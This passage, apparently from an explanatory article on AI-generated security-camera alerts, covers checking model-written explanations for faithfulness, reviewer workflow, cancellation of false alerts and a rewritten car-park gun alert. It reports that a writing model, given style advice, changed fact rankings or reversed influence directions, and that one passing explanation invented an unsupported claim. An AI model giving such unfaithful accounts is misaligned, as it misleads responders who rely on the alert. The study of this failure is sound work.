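2. A language model extracts each fact's value, direction of influence and rank from the text.
3. An ordinary program compares these with the table and lists the errors.
4. The writing model revises the text, and the check runs again.

They started with 100 explanations, deliberately choosing the worst of four sets. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the writing and the checking.

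| Feedback to the writing model | Unfaithful at the start | Unfaithful at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts contain errors | 30 | 3 |
| How to correct them | 30 | 8 or 9, depending on the version |
| Corrections plus advice on smoother prose | 30 | 25 or 28, depending on the version |

The last row suggests that editing alerts for style can make them less accurate. The model that gave style advice sometimes suggested grouping similar facts, which changed their order of importance, or reversing the direction of an influence to match common sense. The gap between the first two rows matters less, because some of the remaining errors were cases where the checker had misread a correct text. Using a vote among five models to interpret the text improved the results for four of the five writing models.

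The check covers only what it extracts. One explanation that passed said a football team's 22 fouls were "likely reflecting poor discipline", although the table contained nothing about discipline. An alert with the correct label, time and camera could also pass with an unsupported remark that the person is "loitering". A stricter check would reject every claim it can't match to the input, but it would still approve "handgun" whenever the detector had wrongly output "handgun".

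Revision also takes time. A system could send a fixed template immediately and add the longer text only after it passes, but then two responders might read different versions.

### The reviewer's first look

A reviewer who reads "man with a handgun" before opening the picture may see a gun in it even if there is none. No experiment on camera alerts seems to have measured this, but it would fit the results for the chemists, who agreed more with a prediction after reading a model's explanation of it. A cautious design would show the picture first, with the place and time, and have the reviewer say what the person is holding before seeing the model's text.

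Besides "validate" and "cancel", a third button for "can't tell" would let the reviewer record doubt and could trigger a request for another camera angle. This option would need a time limit, because waiting for a perfect view could delay the response to a real attack.

Reviewers should probably be told how often alerts are true, although a figure as low as one in 100 may tempt them to stop looking carefully. They would learn from experience anyway that true alerts are rare, and giving them the figure at least reminds them that some are true.

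### Cancelling an alert

A cancellation has to reach everyone who believed the alert. In OASIS's format, a cancellation refers to the original message by its identifier. Telephone systems that are still delivering the alert then stop, broadcasters send the cancellation, and highway signs return to normal. None of this changes what someone has already read or photographed. At Kenwood High School, the principal overlooked a cancellation that arrived as a second text message.

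A safer alert would contain a link to a live page instead of a picture that people can save. If reviewers cancelled the alert, the page would display "CANCELLED" over the image on every screen where it was open. Anyone who opened a forwarded link would also see the correction. People could still take screenshots, so the picture should include an incident number and a reminder to check its status.

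The more people an alert goes to, the more likely it is that someone will miss its cancellation. If each of 15 people has a 95% chance of noticing the cancellation, and their chances are independent, the probability that all of them notice is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. With five people it is 77%. OASIS's format includes an acknowledgement message, which would let a system phone anyone who hasn't replied. The acknowledgement has to come from the person, though, because a phone can confirm delivery before anyone has read the message.

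The Monitoring Association's draft requires a company that learns there is no emergency to contact the emergency agency and try to cancel the response. The cancellation will probably reach the dispatcher, but not a neighbour or teacher who heard about the alert secondhand and may report it again, so it should include the reason. A dispatcher who knows that reviewers saw an umbrella in the east car park at 18:42 may recognise the same umbrella in a new call.

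Cancelling an alert too easily is also dangerous. If p* for an armed response is 4.8%, reviewers should call off the police only when they think the chance of a gun is lower than that. "I can't see a gun" may not be enough if the person's hand is out of view.

### Rewriting the car-park alert

The table below corrects the overstated alert from the car-park example field by field. The detector supplied only "person", "handgun", their positions and a score of 0.62. Past reviews found a gun in about one in 100 similar alerts.

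| Field | Overstated alert | Rewritten alert | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "ACTIVE SHOOTER" | Possible handgun in a person's hand | Nobody has reported shots |
| Certainty | "armed" | About 1 in 100 similar alerts shows a gun | Past reviews support this figure |
| Person | "Man in black hoodie" | One person | The detector did not describe sex or clothing |
| Intention | "looking for students" | Nothing | A single frame gives no evidence of a purpose |
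| Place and time | "east car park" | East car park, camera 14, 18:42 | The guard needs to find the right video |
| Review | Nothing | No one has reviewed the image | The guard shouldn't assume that someone else has |
| Action | "Send officers immediately" | Check the live video now | The probability justifies a look, but not yet an armed response |
| Status | Nothing | Incident 1406, open | A later cancellation can refer to it |

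The detection score stays in the record but not in the message, because a guard could easily take 0.62 for a 62% chance. The guard receives:

> CHECK LIVE VIDEO NOW. Possible handgun in a person's hand, east car park, camera 14, 18:42. No one has reviewed the image. About 1 in 100 similar alerts shows a gun. Incident 1406, open.

Suppose the guard opens the video, sees a dark object and can't identify it. The guard judges that the chance of a gun is now high enough to call the police. The one-in-100 figure no longer applies, because it described alerts that nobody had reviewed. The dispatcher tells the officers:

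> This is an unconfirmed report from a school camera. One person is beside a parked car in the east car park, holding a dark object in their right hand. A guard is watching live and can't tell if it's a gun or a phone. No shots or threats have been seen.

This wording leaves open that the object is a phone, but it doesn't tell the officers that the person is harmless, so they still have a reason to keep their distance. Two minutes later the person lifts the object to one ear and starts talking, and the guard can see its lit screen. The next message goes to everyone who received either of the first two:

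> CANCELLED 18:47, incident 1406. No gun. The guard saw the person make a call with the object on live video. Reply to confirm.

The dispatcher also reads it over the radio, and waits for each officer to answer.
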